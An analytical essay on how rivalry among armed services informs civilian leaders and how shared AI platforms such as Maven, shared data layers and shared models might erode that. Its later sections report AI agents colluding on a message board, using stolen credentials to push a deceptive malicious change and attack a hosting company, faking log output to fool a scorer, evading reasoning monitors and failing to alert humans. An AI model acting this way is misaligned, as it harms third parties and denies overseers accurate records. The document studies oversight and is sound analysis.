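Kimberly Marten Zisk's study of this system, *Engaging the Enemy* (1993), found that Soviet officers changed their doctrine in response to changes in NATO's, without waiting for civilians to push them. This agrees with Gallo's finding about the American Army and counts against the idea that a military monopoly always stagnates. But the officers were solving a military problem they recognised. They had much less reason to ask whether the country needed such a large army, or one prepared to attack.

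Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader in 1985, did want to ask that. He turned to civilian researchers at institutes that studied foreign countries, and Zisk describes how they entered a debate that officers had kept to themselves. Some of them argued that the Soviet Union needed only enough force to defend itself. One, Andrei Kokoshin, studied the 1943 battle of Kursk, in which the Soviet army had worn down a German offensive from prepared defences, with a retired general, Valentin Larionov. Larionov gave the argument some of the professional credibility that Posen expects a maverick to provide. Officers objected that the civilians lacked military knowledge. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 troops.

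Gorbachev already wanted to spend less, so the analysts probably did more to give him arguments and alternatives than to change his mind. He was also lucky. In May 1987 a West German teenager, Mathias Rust, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square, which gave Gorbachev an excuse to replace the defence minister.

The analysts did less to uncover hidden facts. The United States had long complained that a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk broke the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. In 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it did and said that the leadership had taken time to learn the whole truth. Analysts outside the armed forces can use published sources to show that an argument is bad, but they can't reveal secrets they don't have access to.

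The Soviet services had separate knowledge and at least some opposed interests, which are two of the five conditions for rivalry to inform civilians. But they had no reliable way to reach civilians without going through the General Staff, and civilians were poorly equipped to judge the information they received. Gorbachev's analysts did much more to improve civilians' judgement than to improve the services' access to them.

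### Canada's single force

Canada carried out the merger that American reformers had only discussed. Paul Hellyer, who became defence minister in 1963, complained that the army, navy and air force were preparing for different wars. Sapolsky and Friedman treat such disagreement as a source of information, but Hellyer saw it as a failure of planning. He also hoped that savings on administration would pay for new equipment.

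In 1964 Hellyer replaced the three service chiefs with one Chief of the Defence Staff. On 1 February 1968 the services ceased to exist as separate legal bodies, and their members joined the Canadian Armed Forces, which soon had a common green uniform. Rear Admiral William Landymore, the senior naval commander on the Atlantic coast, had openly opposed unification, and Hellyer dismissed him in 1966. Other senior officers left early.

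Canada's merger removed the naval chief who could have told the minister that the navy disagreed. Ships, army units and aircraft still needed different skills, though, and many officers kept their old loyalties. Canada created a single command for its air forces in 1975, brought back distinctive uniforms in the 1980s and restored the names of the army, navy and air force in 2011, but the chief of defence remained above all three.

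The Canadian case counts against Niskanen's theory. Pierre Trudeau's government froze the defence budget in 1969, the year after unification, and cut the forces from about 98,000 people to little more than 80,000. The money Hellyer had wanted for new equipment did not appear either. This shows that civilians can keep control of spending when they face a single military organisation, but not that the merger saved money, since Trudeau had other priorities.

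A much later dispute over the F-35 fighter shows that a minister or parliament overseeing a merged force might look to auditors for hidden information. In 2012 Canada's Auditor General told Parliament that the defence department had privately estimated a cost of about $25 billion over 20 years, while its public figure was under $15 billion. An independent army or navy would have had an interest in exposing the gap, because either could have used the money, but both might still have kept quiet. In the United States the Air Force, Navy and Marines all bought versions of the F-35, and Friedman suggests that a service building a competing aircraft would have publicised the F-35's flaws. Separate services that share a weapon may be as quiet about its flaws as a merged force would be.

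### Rivalry without an arbiter in Japan

Imperial Japan's army and navy had the opposite problem. They were so hostile to each other that the army built its own transport submarines during the Second World War. Since 1907 the army had planned mainly for war with Russia and the navy for war with the United States. Each had its own intelligence, staff and strategy.

No civilian could use these differences. Under the constitution of 1889 the armed forces answered to the emperor, and their chiefs could report to him without going through the cabinet. For much of the period, the ministers for the army and navy had to be serving officers, so either service could bring down a government by withdrawing its minister and refusing to name another. A prime minister who tried to favor the service with the better case might lose his cabinet. The emperor had the formal authority to choose, but he usually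 approved what the services had already agreed. In 1936 they agreed on a policy of preparing against both the Soviet Union and the United States, which gave each service a justification for its budget.

In October 1941 Japan's prime minister, Konoe Fumimaro, wanted to avoid war with the United States. Many admirals doubted that Japan could win a long war, and some army leaders indicated they might hold back if the navy said so officially. Navy Minister Oikawa Koshiro refused to say it and left the decision to Konoe, who soon resigned and was replaced by General Tojo Hideki. The navy had justified its budget for decades by preparing to fight the United States, so admitting that it could not win would have given the army a powerful argument against that budget. Rivalry can therefore give a service a stronger reason to hide its weakness.

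Three years later the navy claimed to have sunk many American aircraft carriers near Taiwan. Its staff soon realised that this was false but did not properly inform the army. The army sent reinforcements to Leyte, in the Philippines, to fight a decisive battle, partly because it believed the claim. Each service kept what it knew from the other as well as from civilians.

### What a merger takes away

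Of the five conditions, separate knowledge is the most likely to survive a merger of services staffed by people. A submarine commander still knows things that a tank commander does not, even if they wear the same uniform. Independent judgement can also survive, though it will probably weaken if officers attend the same schools and depend on the same superiors for promotion.

A merger mainly weakens the services' opposed interests and their route to civilians. Branches inside the merged force still compete for money, but their common commander has a strong reason to settle disputes before a minister hears of them. In Canada, the services lost their route to civilians first, when Hellyer abolished the service chiefs four years before he abolished the services themselves.

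Whether civilians are willing and able to reward the better argument depends mostly on politics, not on the number of services. Japan had two independent services, but nobody could judge between them. In Canada, Trudeau was able to cut the armed forces even though they were a single service.

Collusion does much of the damage that a merger does to the services' opposed interests, but civilians can reverse it more easily. American service chiefs still have the right to dissent, and a president who moved money between the services would give them a reason to use it. After a merger, a government would first have to rebuild a separate service whose leaders could speak for it.

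## What unification by AI means

Canada merged its services by law, so the change was public. AI could unify an army, a navy and an air force less visibly, while each keeps its own chief, budget and uniform. The services might share data, a vendor's software, an AI model or an automated command system, and they can share any one of these without sharing the other three.

An AI-run force need not be unified. Three services could each rely on AI but keep separate data, software and models. They would then compete much as they do now, with smaller staffs.

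### Four layers

Services share data and a network when the staff of each can read the same records, such as radar tracks, fuel stocks and casualty reports. The US Army is building something like this within one service. Its Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2) will give units a common data layer, but many companies will supply the software that uses it. In October 2026 the Army awarded nine of them $93.6 million to build applications (Ceder 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). Three services organised this way would see the same facts but work on them with different tools. The example is imperfect because one company, the defence technology firm Anduril, leads the work on the data layer itself.

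A platform is software that gathers data and presents options to commanders. Services share one when their staffs all plan in the same vendor's product. They can still see different data, since an administrator can limit what each account shows, and use different AI models, since one platform can run several. NATO comes close to this arrangement. It adopted an American platform, the Maven Smart System, in March 2025, according to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026), but its member states still have their own forces and intelligence services.

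The underlying model is the trained AI model that does the reasoning inside a platform. In March 2026, the Marine Corps kept the Maven platform but ruled out using Anthropic's Claude models in it, after the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic. Colonel Arlon Smith, who directs the Marines' command-and-control project, confirmed the decision on Claude to the defence publisher Janes (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Conversely, an army and a navy could buy command software from competing vendors whose products both send queries to the same model.

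A force has a single automated chain of command when software assigns tasks to units of every service and those units act without a separate decision by their own service's staff. The U.S. nuclear war plan of 1960 had this structure without the automation, since one staff in Omaha assigned targets to both Navy submarines and Air Force bombers. If software had done that staff's work, the United States would have had a single automated chain of command over services that otherwise shared little.

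### The Maven Smart System

The United States has gone furthest with the shared platform. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects of interest in footage from drones and satellites. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the software company Palantir became the main supplier. The resulting Maven Smart System now combines drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports and other data on one map.

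Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, publicly demonstrated the Maven Smart System in March 2026. According to the trade news site DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, a user clicks on an object on the map to turn it into a detection, which enters a workflow. The software then generates possible courses of action and helps staff identify the best aircraft or weapon for the target. After selecting one, they can send the task onward from the same screen. By Stanley's count, staff previously had to move between eight or nine systems to do this.

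Palantir's first contract for the Maven Smart System, in May 2024, had a ceiling of $480 million and initially covered five combatant commands. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every combatant command used Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The war with Iran then brought in many more users. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the number had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

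On 1 October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, including the reserves. It had previously limited access to certain commands and one secret network. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) also reports that some 5,500 Marines had used the system in the month before an August training summit. That is roughly 3 per cent of the active-duty Marine Corps. The total of 100,000 users is also small compared with the size of the Army and the Navy. But a platform for commanders and their analysts can shape what a force does even if most of its members never log in.

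### The memorandum of 9 March

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of the fiscal year in September. A program of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, so it is much harder to drop than an experiment. He also wanted AI-enabled decision-making to become the "cornerstone" of the effort to connect all the services' sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*.

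The memorandum divided responsibility for Maven. Administration and oversight were to move from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to a program office under Stanley, and all contracts were to move to an existing Army agreement. This is presumably the agreement Palantir signed in 2025, worth up to $10 billion over ten years, which GovCon Wire reports merged 75 contracts into one. So the Army handles purchasing for a platform that every service uses, while a central Pentagon office manages it.

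Maven's ownership is less clear. According to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, a Marine Corps message describes it as government-owned and contractor-operated, with data and interfaces that belong to the Defense Department. But Stanley has described it as Palantir's "software-as-a-service product", and customers normally rent such software. The government's claim to the data is probably stronger than its claim to the code.

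It is also not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. Feinberg had given officials almost two dozen tasks to finish by then, but he let the research and engineering office change the timetable if a task would delay delivery to the forces. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the schedule was aggressive for something that had grown so fast. On 22 September, Harper still described the transition as work that leaders had to finish by the end of the month. The starting point is confusing too, because Palantir announced in 2024 that Project Maven had become a program of record in 2023, under the geospatial agency.

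The missing confirmation matters fairly little here, since Maven had reached every combatant command before Feinberg wrote his memorandum. Probasco doubted that the system itself needed the new status. She thought the status was meant to tell the services that they now had to organise training and maintenance. She also worried that formal management might stifle a system that had succeeded because it had so little structure.

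### What Maven has replaced

Stanley said in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems the military used to analyse data, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). This rough count is close to the eight or nine systems he had mentioned in his March demonstration, so he may have been counting the same ones.

The Marines have replaced their manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. Units use these reports to tell higher headquarters what they are doing and what condition they are in, so Maven now carries some of the information that officers send up their own chain of command, as well as information about the enemy.

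Maven is also spreading beyond operations. Executive Gov, summarising Stanley's remarks, lists logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budgeting data among its new uses. The war with Iran had shown that the Pentagon needed better information on its munitions stocks. Much of this is still a goal. Stanley told Harper's conference audience that the department was "really good" at tactical uses but not at connecting its logistics and supply data to procurement. He wants to be able to plan for fights of 90, 120 or 180 days.

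For civilian leverage, these additions matter more than the targeting, because services argue for money with figures on readiness, stocks and costs.

### Many models, perhaps few in use

The Pentagon has moved away from dependence on a single supplier of AI models. By September 2026, its main portal for generative AI, GenAI.mil, offered OpenAI's and xAI's products alongside Google's Gemini. Marines use the portal for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, according to Semper Admin Portal's *Enterprise AI, Data, and Software Platforms*. The guide lists GenAI.mil, Maven and the War Data Platform, which is used to analyse large amounts of Marine Corps data, among six separate platforms meant to save units from buying their own tools. The Marine Corps is therefore standardising its software even while the choice of models grows.

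In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to use their AI on classified networks: Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it would have been irresponsible to rely on only one company, according to an Associated Press story carried by Newsmax.

The seven agreements may involve fewer than seven independent models. Amazon and Microsoft had long worked with the military in classified settings, and the Associated Press could not tell whether the new agreements changed much for them. Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, although it also makes open-source models. The Pentagon has not published a list of which service uses which model for which task. If every service chose the same model, the force would share one underlying model despite having seven suppliers.

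One supplier may already do most of the language work inside Maven while others remain available. Il Foglio reports that OpenAI has replaced Anthropic there, and the Associated Press describes OpenAI's March agreement as effectively substituting ChatGPT for Claude in classified environments. These reports do not show that OpenAI's models do all of Maven's language work.

Maven also depends on models that recognise objects in images, and a choice of chatbots does not diversify those models. Stanley told Harper's audience that "we're developing those algorithms, we're pushing them out", which sounds as if they are developed centrally for many users. The Army and the Marines could therefore use different chatbots to write reports and still rely on the same detection model.

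Cost may push the services further toward sharing one model. Mazol said that the Pentagon could not train a model on classified data in commercial data centres and was short of secure computing power. The Pentagon has asked Congress to fund government-owned centres that contractors would run. While secure computing power is scarce, training a separate model for each service will be expensive, and officials will have a respectable reason to train one and share it.

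### The networks that the services still run

The Pentagon plans to link all these systems through Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), which is meant to pass data between the sensors, weapons and commanders of every service and of allied countries. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, explains in *Defense Command and Control* that CJADC2 is a concept for guiding investment rather than a single programme. Each service has therefore been building its own part.

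Six years into the effort, GAO (2025) found that the services were pursuing projects "largely in isolation" and without clear goals, and expected this to make the delivery of new capabilities slow and inefficient. The isolation helps keep the services' knowledge separate, but it is a disadvantage in war, when an Army battery may need to hit a target that only a Navy aircraft can see.

The Army has recently unified the most. For about a year it ran two competing versions of NGC2. Anduril built one from scratch with the 4th Infantry Division, while Lockheed Martin upgraded an existing network for the 25th Infantry Division. On 22 June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead a common data layer, with software from Palantir and a smaller firm, Raft. DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026) reports that Lockheed will now help install Anduril's layer in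 the 25th Infantry Division.

Some variety will survive above the data layer. *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (U.S. Army, 2026) reports that each division's lead contractor still tailors applications, algorithms and hardware to that division's missions. Anduril said in a statement that "no single company should control every element" of the Army's command system (quoted in Lawrence, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, 2026). The company has an interest in saying so, because it leads the layer on which everyone else's products will depend.

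Most of the Army does not have the system yet. The new contract starts with $162.8 million to extend the data layer to I Corps, which commands four divisions in the Pacific. The Army planned to equip all 11 divisions within five years, and Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* (2026) quotes then Army secretary Dan Driscoll as wanting to do it in two or three. About 10,000 people took part in a test in the Mojave Desert in July, according to Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system* (2026). Senior leaders declared it a success, but Lawrence reports that soldiers were also handling new drones that were not connected to NGC2 and cooled overheating equipment with T-shirts soaked in ice water.

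The Navy's equivalent is Project Overmatch, which *5 Key Navy Project Overmatch Updates* (Host, 2026) describes as the Navy's contribution to CJADC2. A Marine, Colonel Craig Clarkson, has managed it since June 2026. He previously helped run Project Dynamis, the Marines' parallel effort and one of the two groups putting Maven into use in the Marine Corps. *Overmatch's New PM Brings a Fast-Follower Approach to C2* (Lyons-Burt, 2026) reports that Clarkson prefers integrating existing systems to building new ones. His appointment suggests that the Navy's and the Marines' networks may grow closer, though one appointment is slight evidence and the Lyons-Burt article promotes a conference at which Clarkson was to speak.

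The Air Force shows the least sign of giving up its own battle network. The network belongs to the Department of the Air Force, which also oversees the Space Force, and consists of more than 50 programs of record under a separate acquisition office. Brigadier General Joshua Williams, named to lead the office from August, promised to "break down stovepipes", according to DVIDS's *Williams selected to lead DAF PAE C3BM* (2026), but military officials have made such promises for decades.

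These networks increasingly share data and some vendors, but they remain separate. Palantir supplies both Maven and part of the Army's data layer, so two systems that look separate in the budget depend on the same company. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon has requested more than $2 billion to get beyond "fragmented" systems and put command software on "a single pane of glass", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027*. Il Foglio reports $2.3 billion for Maven alone, which may well be the same request.

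Feinberg has also asked for a plan that considers putting one manager over all CJADC2 work, perhaps with Maven under the same office. A former senior defence official favoured such a manager, telling DefenseScoop that somebody has to set priorities. The official also warned that if Palantir made Maven the platform that all the others depended on, it "would lock them in for a decade".

### People still give the orders

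No armed force is AI-run today. Systems such as Maven sort data, suggest targets and pass on tasks under human commanders. After Stanley's demonstration, the former official told DefenseScoop that viewers would conclude AI was running the war in the Middle East, and added, "It isn't." At least one of the May agreements calls for human oversight when an AI system acts autonomously or semi-autonomously on a mission.

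Human command does not guarantee careful human judgement. Terrill reports that officials claim to have used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of the war, or about one every three minutes. Many people worked at the same time, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target. But at that pace, commanders must have relied heavily on the software to decide what reached them. The officials did not say how often people rejected Maven's proposals, which would be much better evidence of who was deciding.

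The former official distinguished a platform that shows commanders a common picture from one that they command through. Maven began as the first kind and could become the second, with officers directing attacks from it instead of passing its suggestions to others for review. Even then, it would be a single chain of automated command only if its tasks bypassed the services' own staffs.

| Layer | Position in the United States, October 2026 |
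|---|---|
| Shared data and network | Partial. The Army has chosen a common data layer but has equipped few units. The Navy and the Air Force run their own networks. |
| Shared platform from one vendor | Well advanced. Every combatant command uses Maven, and all Marine commands have access. The services also keep other command software. |
| Shared underlying model | Not across the force. Several suppliers are available, but one may do most of the language work inside Maven. |
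| Single chain of automated command | None. Software proposes and passes on tasks, and human commanders decide. |

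## Hidden information under one network or one model

If AI unified the force, service chiefs might keep their titles and budgets but have nothing new to tell a president. The argument for this has four premises, one for each of the first four conditions under which rivalry informs civilians.

1. Separate knowledge. Services on one network see the same data, so no service has facts of its own to reveal.
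2. Independent judgement. Services that use one model judge the data in the same way, so they all miss the same flaws.
3. Opposed interests. Copies of one model gain nothing by exposing one another.
4. A route to civilians. Software can reach civilians only through the people who run it.

If all four premises are true, a president who asks three services about a weapon gets the same answer from each. Accusations require every condition to be met, so any one of the premises, if completely true, would end them. The remaining condition, that civilians can and will reward the better case, depends much more on politics than on software.

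When the services share a network, each has less knowledge that the others lack, and sharing an AI model makes their judgements less independent. They will probably keep their opposed interests and their route to civilian leaders until AI systems replace the people who now argue for each service. Maven, which every American combatant command uses, has replaced software and paperwork but not those people.

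### Pooled data and direct questions

In 1960 the Navy could tell Eisenhower about faults in the nuclear war plan because it had its own officers in Omaha and its own estimates of Soviet targets. If every staff had read the same records, the Navy could still have argued about what they meant, but it would have had less new information to give him.

Pooled data also lets each service learn more about its rivals. A Navy analyst could look up how often the Air Force's bombers are fit to fly instead of guessing. If shared records raised a rival's chance of finding a weapon's flaw from 80 to 95 per cent, and the rival still reported only half the flaws it found, civilians would learn of the flaw in 47.5 per cent of cases instead of 40. A shared network can increase what rivals tell civilians, provided the rivals still want to tell them.

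A more serious objection is that civilians who can query the network themselves may not need an informer. A secretary of defense with access could ask how many missiles are left, how long they would last in a war and which units have reported themselves unready. He would get in minutes information that it once took a rival navy to extract. The Pentagon's plans for Maven would make such questions possible.

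Direct access would also mean that information passes through fewer levels. If reports lose a tenth of their accuracy at each level on the way up, as orders lost force on the way down in Tullock's illustration, a figure that passes through two levels instead of ten keeps 81 per cent of its accuracy instead of 35. A civilian who looks up the number of Soviet missiles in a database also avoids some of the exaggeration that comes from rival services trying to justify new weapons, such as a bomber.

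This objection seems right for facts that the services already record. A minister who wants to know how many aircraft can fly today is better off with a good database than with a general from a rival service.

But the answer to a query depends on who supplies it. Rathjens and McNamara asked much the same question in Omaha and got very different answers. Somebody also has to know what to ask, and in Rathjens's case the Navy apparently prompted the visit.

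### What a common system leaves out

Whoever configures a shared system decides what it collects, what it shows and to whom. The planners in Omaha had counted only blast damage, so Eisenhower could not have learned from their data how many people the fires would kill. The Army and the Navy could object to what the plan ignored because they had their own staffs, who thought it mattered.

An AI system for a whole force would contain many choices, such as which sensors feed it, how long it keeps old records and what chance of success counts as enough. These choices look technical, so civilians may never hear of them. But one such setting can double the force that planners say they need, as York's figures for McNamara showed. If one program office chose that setting for every service, probably no rival staff would work out how large a force a different setting would require.

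People may also change what they write once they know who will read it. A commander probably has more reason to overstate his unit's readiness if his report goes straight to the secretary of defense than if it stops at the next headquarters.

A civilian could try to check the system by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning that many AI models write out as they work. This text is more detailed than anything a general gives a minister, but it is an imperfect guide to what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with its GPT-6 Astra model, reports that Astra can control this text better than its predecessor could and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. In some tests, Astra evaded monitors that read its reasoning.

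Most of that evidence comes from adversarial tests, in which researchers told the model to evade the monitors. OpenAI rates Astra as better behaved overall than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need methods beyond the chain of thought. A defence ministry would be in a weaker position than OpenAI, which trained the model and can test it at will.

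The log of an AI system's actions can also be false. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is a copy of a model that works through a long task by itself, issuing commands to a computer. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI for six days. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found at least 96 transcripts, out of about 1,300, in which agents faked part of the record. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST".

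All the fakes METR found were small trials and easy to spot, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool an automated scorer, not people. But a minister who relied on such logs would need to know that the agents could not alter them.

The claim that pooling data ends separate knowledge is therefore about half right. Pooling would give civilians many facts they never had, but they would lose the separate service staffs who decide, for selfish reasons, that something else is worth measuring.

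### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

In the earlier example, two rival reviewers each missed 20 per cent of flaws and judged either independently or identically. Between these extremes, with a correlation of *r* between their misses, the probability that both miss a flaw is

0.2² + *r* × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.16*r*.

That comes to 4 per cent when *r* is 0, 12 per cent when it is 0.5, and 20 per cent when it is 1, at which point the second reviewer adds nothing. The premise about judgement is, in effect, that *r* is close to 1 when two services use the same model.

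It may be lower than that, because models usually choose their words partly at random and two staffs would give a model different documents and instructions. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compares AI reviewers that continue the same conversation, start a fresh one or use a different model. It reports a 52.2 per cent overlap between the findings of reviewers using the same model, meaning that both reported about half of the defects that either reported. This suggests that a second review by the same model can find something new, though the overlap isn't a value of *r* because it also depends on how many defects each reviewer finds.

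Models from different companies are less independent than they may seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another 14,042. When two models in the larger group were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected from random choice. In the smaller group, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent. Errors were also strongly correlated when 20 models rated how well job applicants' résumés fitted 30 jobs.

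Models from the same company were more likely to give the same wrong answers to the multiple-choice questions. So were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from a firm called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A defence ministry that bought both to get a second opinion would not have got an independent one.

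Shared errors also make reviews unreliable. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another's answers, the grader accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It therefore overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated stronger ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity more strictly, starting from a measure that allows for chance. Two reviewers who are each right 80 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong in 68 per cent of cases by chance alone (0.64 + 0.04). If they match in 84 per cent of cases, which is halfway from 68 to 100, *r* is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for whether two wrong answers are the same and how much confidence each model assigns to them.

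Goel and colleagues then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. In a separate experiment, nine models judged the answers of others, and each favoured models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51. The researchers caution that they tested models mainly on multiple-choice questions and did not establish cause and effect.

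Newer studies give values of *r*. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports 0.42 for leading models from different companies, almost the same as the 0.40 it found among Google's Gemini models. If *r* is 0.4 and two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of flaws, about 10 per cent of flaws will get past both. The second reviewer catches nearly half of what the first missed, whereas an independent reviewer would catch four-fifths.

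Adding more judges of the same kind helps little. A panel of *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r* is equivalent to about *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes. With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more judges could never raise the total above 2.6. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, though independent errors would have made all nine wrong on fewer than one item. The judges were therefore all wrong on 15 per cent of the items where they were either all right or all wrong.

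The kind of model matters more than the number of models. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, adding five open-weight models, which anyone can download, to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent votes on one set of questions from 1.88 to 3.83. The open-weight models were less accurate, but they made different errors. More independent evidence did not always produce the most accurate majority vote.

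None of these tests resembles a review of a war plan. Some of the shared errors may also come from mistakes in the answer key, because good models that all answer a question correctly will all be marked wrong if the official answer is wrong. That could explain part of the finding that accurate models make similar errors, though it could not easily explain why AI judges favour models like themselves.

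METR encountered a related problem when its investigators had too many transcripts to read and gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They found that its reviews often favoured the agent under review. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocent description, and the AI reviewer's account did not make the deception clear. A second AI reviewer suggested that the first might have been too severe, since other agents had approved the change. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of a different OpenAI model, so Sol was probably not just favouring its own copies.

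### When a better model gives worse oversight

Services that accept some shared errors in return for a more accurate model can all end up worse off, even if the choice is reasonable for each of them. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that this can happen in a model where two firms each hire one candidate, in random order. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use a common algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. The firm that chooses second must take the best remaining name on its list. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, with the same errors, whereas its own ranking would have been an independent assessment of the candidates. Under fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm gains by adopting the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two hires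 are worse on average than if neither had adopted it.

Something similar can happen with flaws in weapons. Suppose the army's and the navy's reviewers each miss 20 per cent of flaws, independently, and a vendor offers both services a model that misses only 10 per cent. Each service improves its own reviews by switching. But if both switch, and the model makes the same mistakes for each, the share of flaws that nobody finds rises from 4 to 10 per cent.

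*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) is more reassuring. It calculates the largest possible loss in its model of a hiring market with shared advice, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves open how far the result applies to other models. Hiring is also a poor guide to oversight in one respect, because one flaw that every reviewer missed can lose a war, whereas a labour market can do well on average despite some bad hires.

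The measured correlations, however, make sharing a model look less harmful, because the harm depends heavily on what the model replaces. If the two services' separate reviewers already had errors correlated at 0.4, civilians would be missing about 10 per cent of flaws before the switch. Moving both services to a model that misses 10 per cent would then barely change how many flaws civilians miss.

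The loss may be small if a single model replaces two AI models from different companies. It is probably larger if the model replaces an army staff and a navy staff, although these studies don't measure how often such staffs make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues cite research by Wenger and Kenett, who found that AI models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. Human staffs are not fully independent either. In 1960, for example, the Army and the Navy coordinated their objections to the nuclear war plan.

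### Would copies of one model expose each other?

A navy exposes an air force's mistakes because it wants the air force's money. An AI model has no budget or career, so whether it exposes another copy's mistakes depends on how its developer trained it and what its users tell it to do. The Hugging Face incident gives some evidence of what happens when nobody has told a model to expose other copies.

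OpenAI had given each agent a particular program to break into through a particular flaw, as part of a benchmark called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. But the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and about 1,200 agents came to use this message board. They wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

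METR counted 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack, and more than 90 per cent joined in. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their instructions. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. METR describes only one agent that refused outright, after concluding that the activity was malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines.

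METR searched all its transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered telling a person, and none that did. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others saw no way to report what they had found and did not look for one. Some raised the alarm on the message board, which meant telling the agents that were causing the problem.

The agents sometimes restrained one another. One wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access. The first agent obeyed, but the agents never raised the objection outside the group.

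The agents did not become rivals, even though each had its own task to pass and its own score. They shared their methods freely, and METR noticed no attempts to free-ride on others' work. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, and one agent did so after another asked it to accept "permadeath". Several of these agents thought they had already spoiled their scores, so they may have had little to lose.

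This is weak evidence about rival services, because one agent's success took nothing from another, whereas a dollar for the Navy may be a dollar less for the Air Force. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. The impossible tasks gave many of them a common problem, too. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry and could remove non-public information from the text, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where it notes otherwise.

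The incident is evidence against the hope that copies of a model will report each other's misconduct unprompted, but it doesn't show whether they would do so on instruction. A navy could order its copy to search the air force's plans for errors, and the model might do this very well. However, whoever runs the common system could cancel the order for every service at once, which is much easier than suppressing the ambition that motivates an admiral to look for such errors.

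### Reaching civilians

A service chief can testify to Congress, although Admiral Denfeld lost his post for doing so. An AI system can't request a hearing. If it finds a flaw while drafting a plan, the finding goes to the officer who asked for the plan, and that officer may have good reason to hide it.

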